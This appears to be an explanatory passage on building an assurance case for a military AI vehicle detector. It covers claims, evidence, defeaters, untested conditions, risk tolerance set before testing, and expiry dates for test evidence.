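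### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Its authors start with a broad claim, break it into smaller ones that evidence can support, and explain why the evidence supports them. The Department of Defense recommends that they also record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be wrong, and answer each one. Part of the case for the vehicle detector might look like this:

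| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It fails on at most 3% of ordinary missions | 100 representative simulated runs, no failures | The simulator may draw haze badly | Compare with live flights in haze |
| Slight sensor noise does not hide a truck | Proofs for 200 of 300 stored frames | The solver did not finish on the other 100 | Limit the claim to the 200 frames |
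| Crews do not use it over snow | A written ban and a weather check before take-off | Snow may start during the flight | The analyst switches the detector off |

Setting the evidence out like this makes gaps easier to see. The third row depends entirely on an analyst noticing snow, so the testers should check in an exercise whether analysts do notice it. The Department of Defense cautions that these cases take a lot of time, can become very complicated and give no easy way to calculate overall confidence. Claims that rest on the same simulator are also exposed to the same errors.

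The case should name the untested regions. An entry might state that nobody has flown the detector at dusk over snow, that its performance there is unknown, and that crews may not use it there without the written approval of a particular officer. The guidebook recommends that, before deployment, owners document the risk they will tolerate and the range of behaviour they will accept. They are then less likely to adjust the standard to fit the results.

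The evidence also needs an expiry date. The detector's owners might choose twelve months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or the unit changes its cameras or moves to a new region. Richard and colleagues, who think test evidence for military agents can support only narrow claims, also want expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. That owner's job is to withdraw permission when a condition is met, even if the detector still seems to be working.
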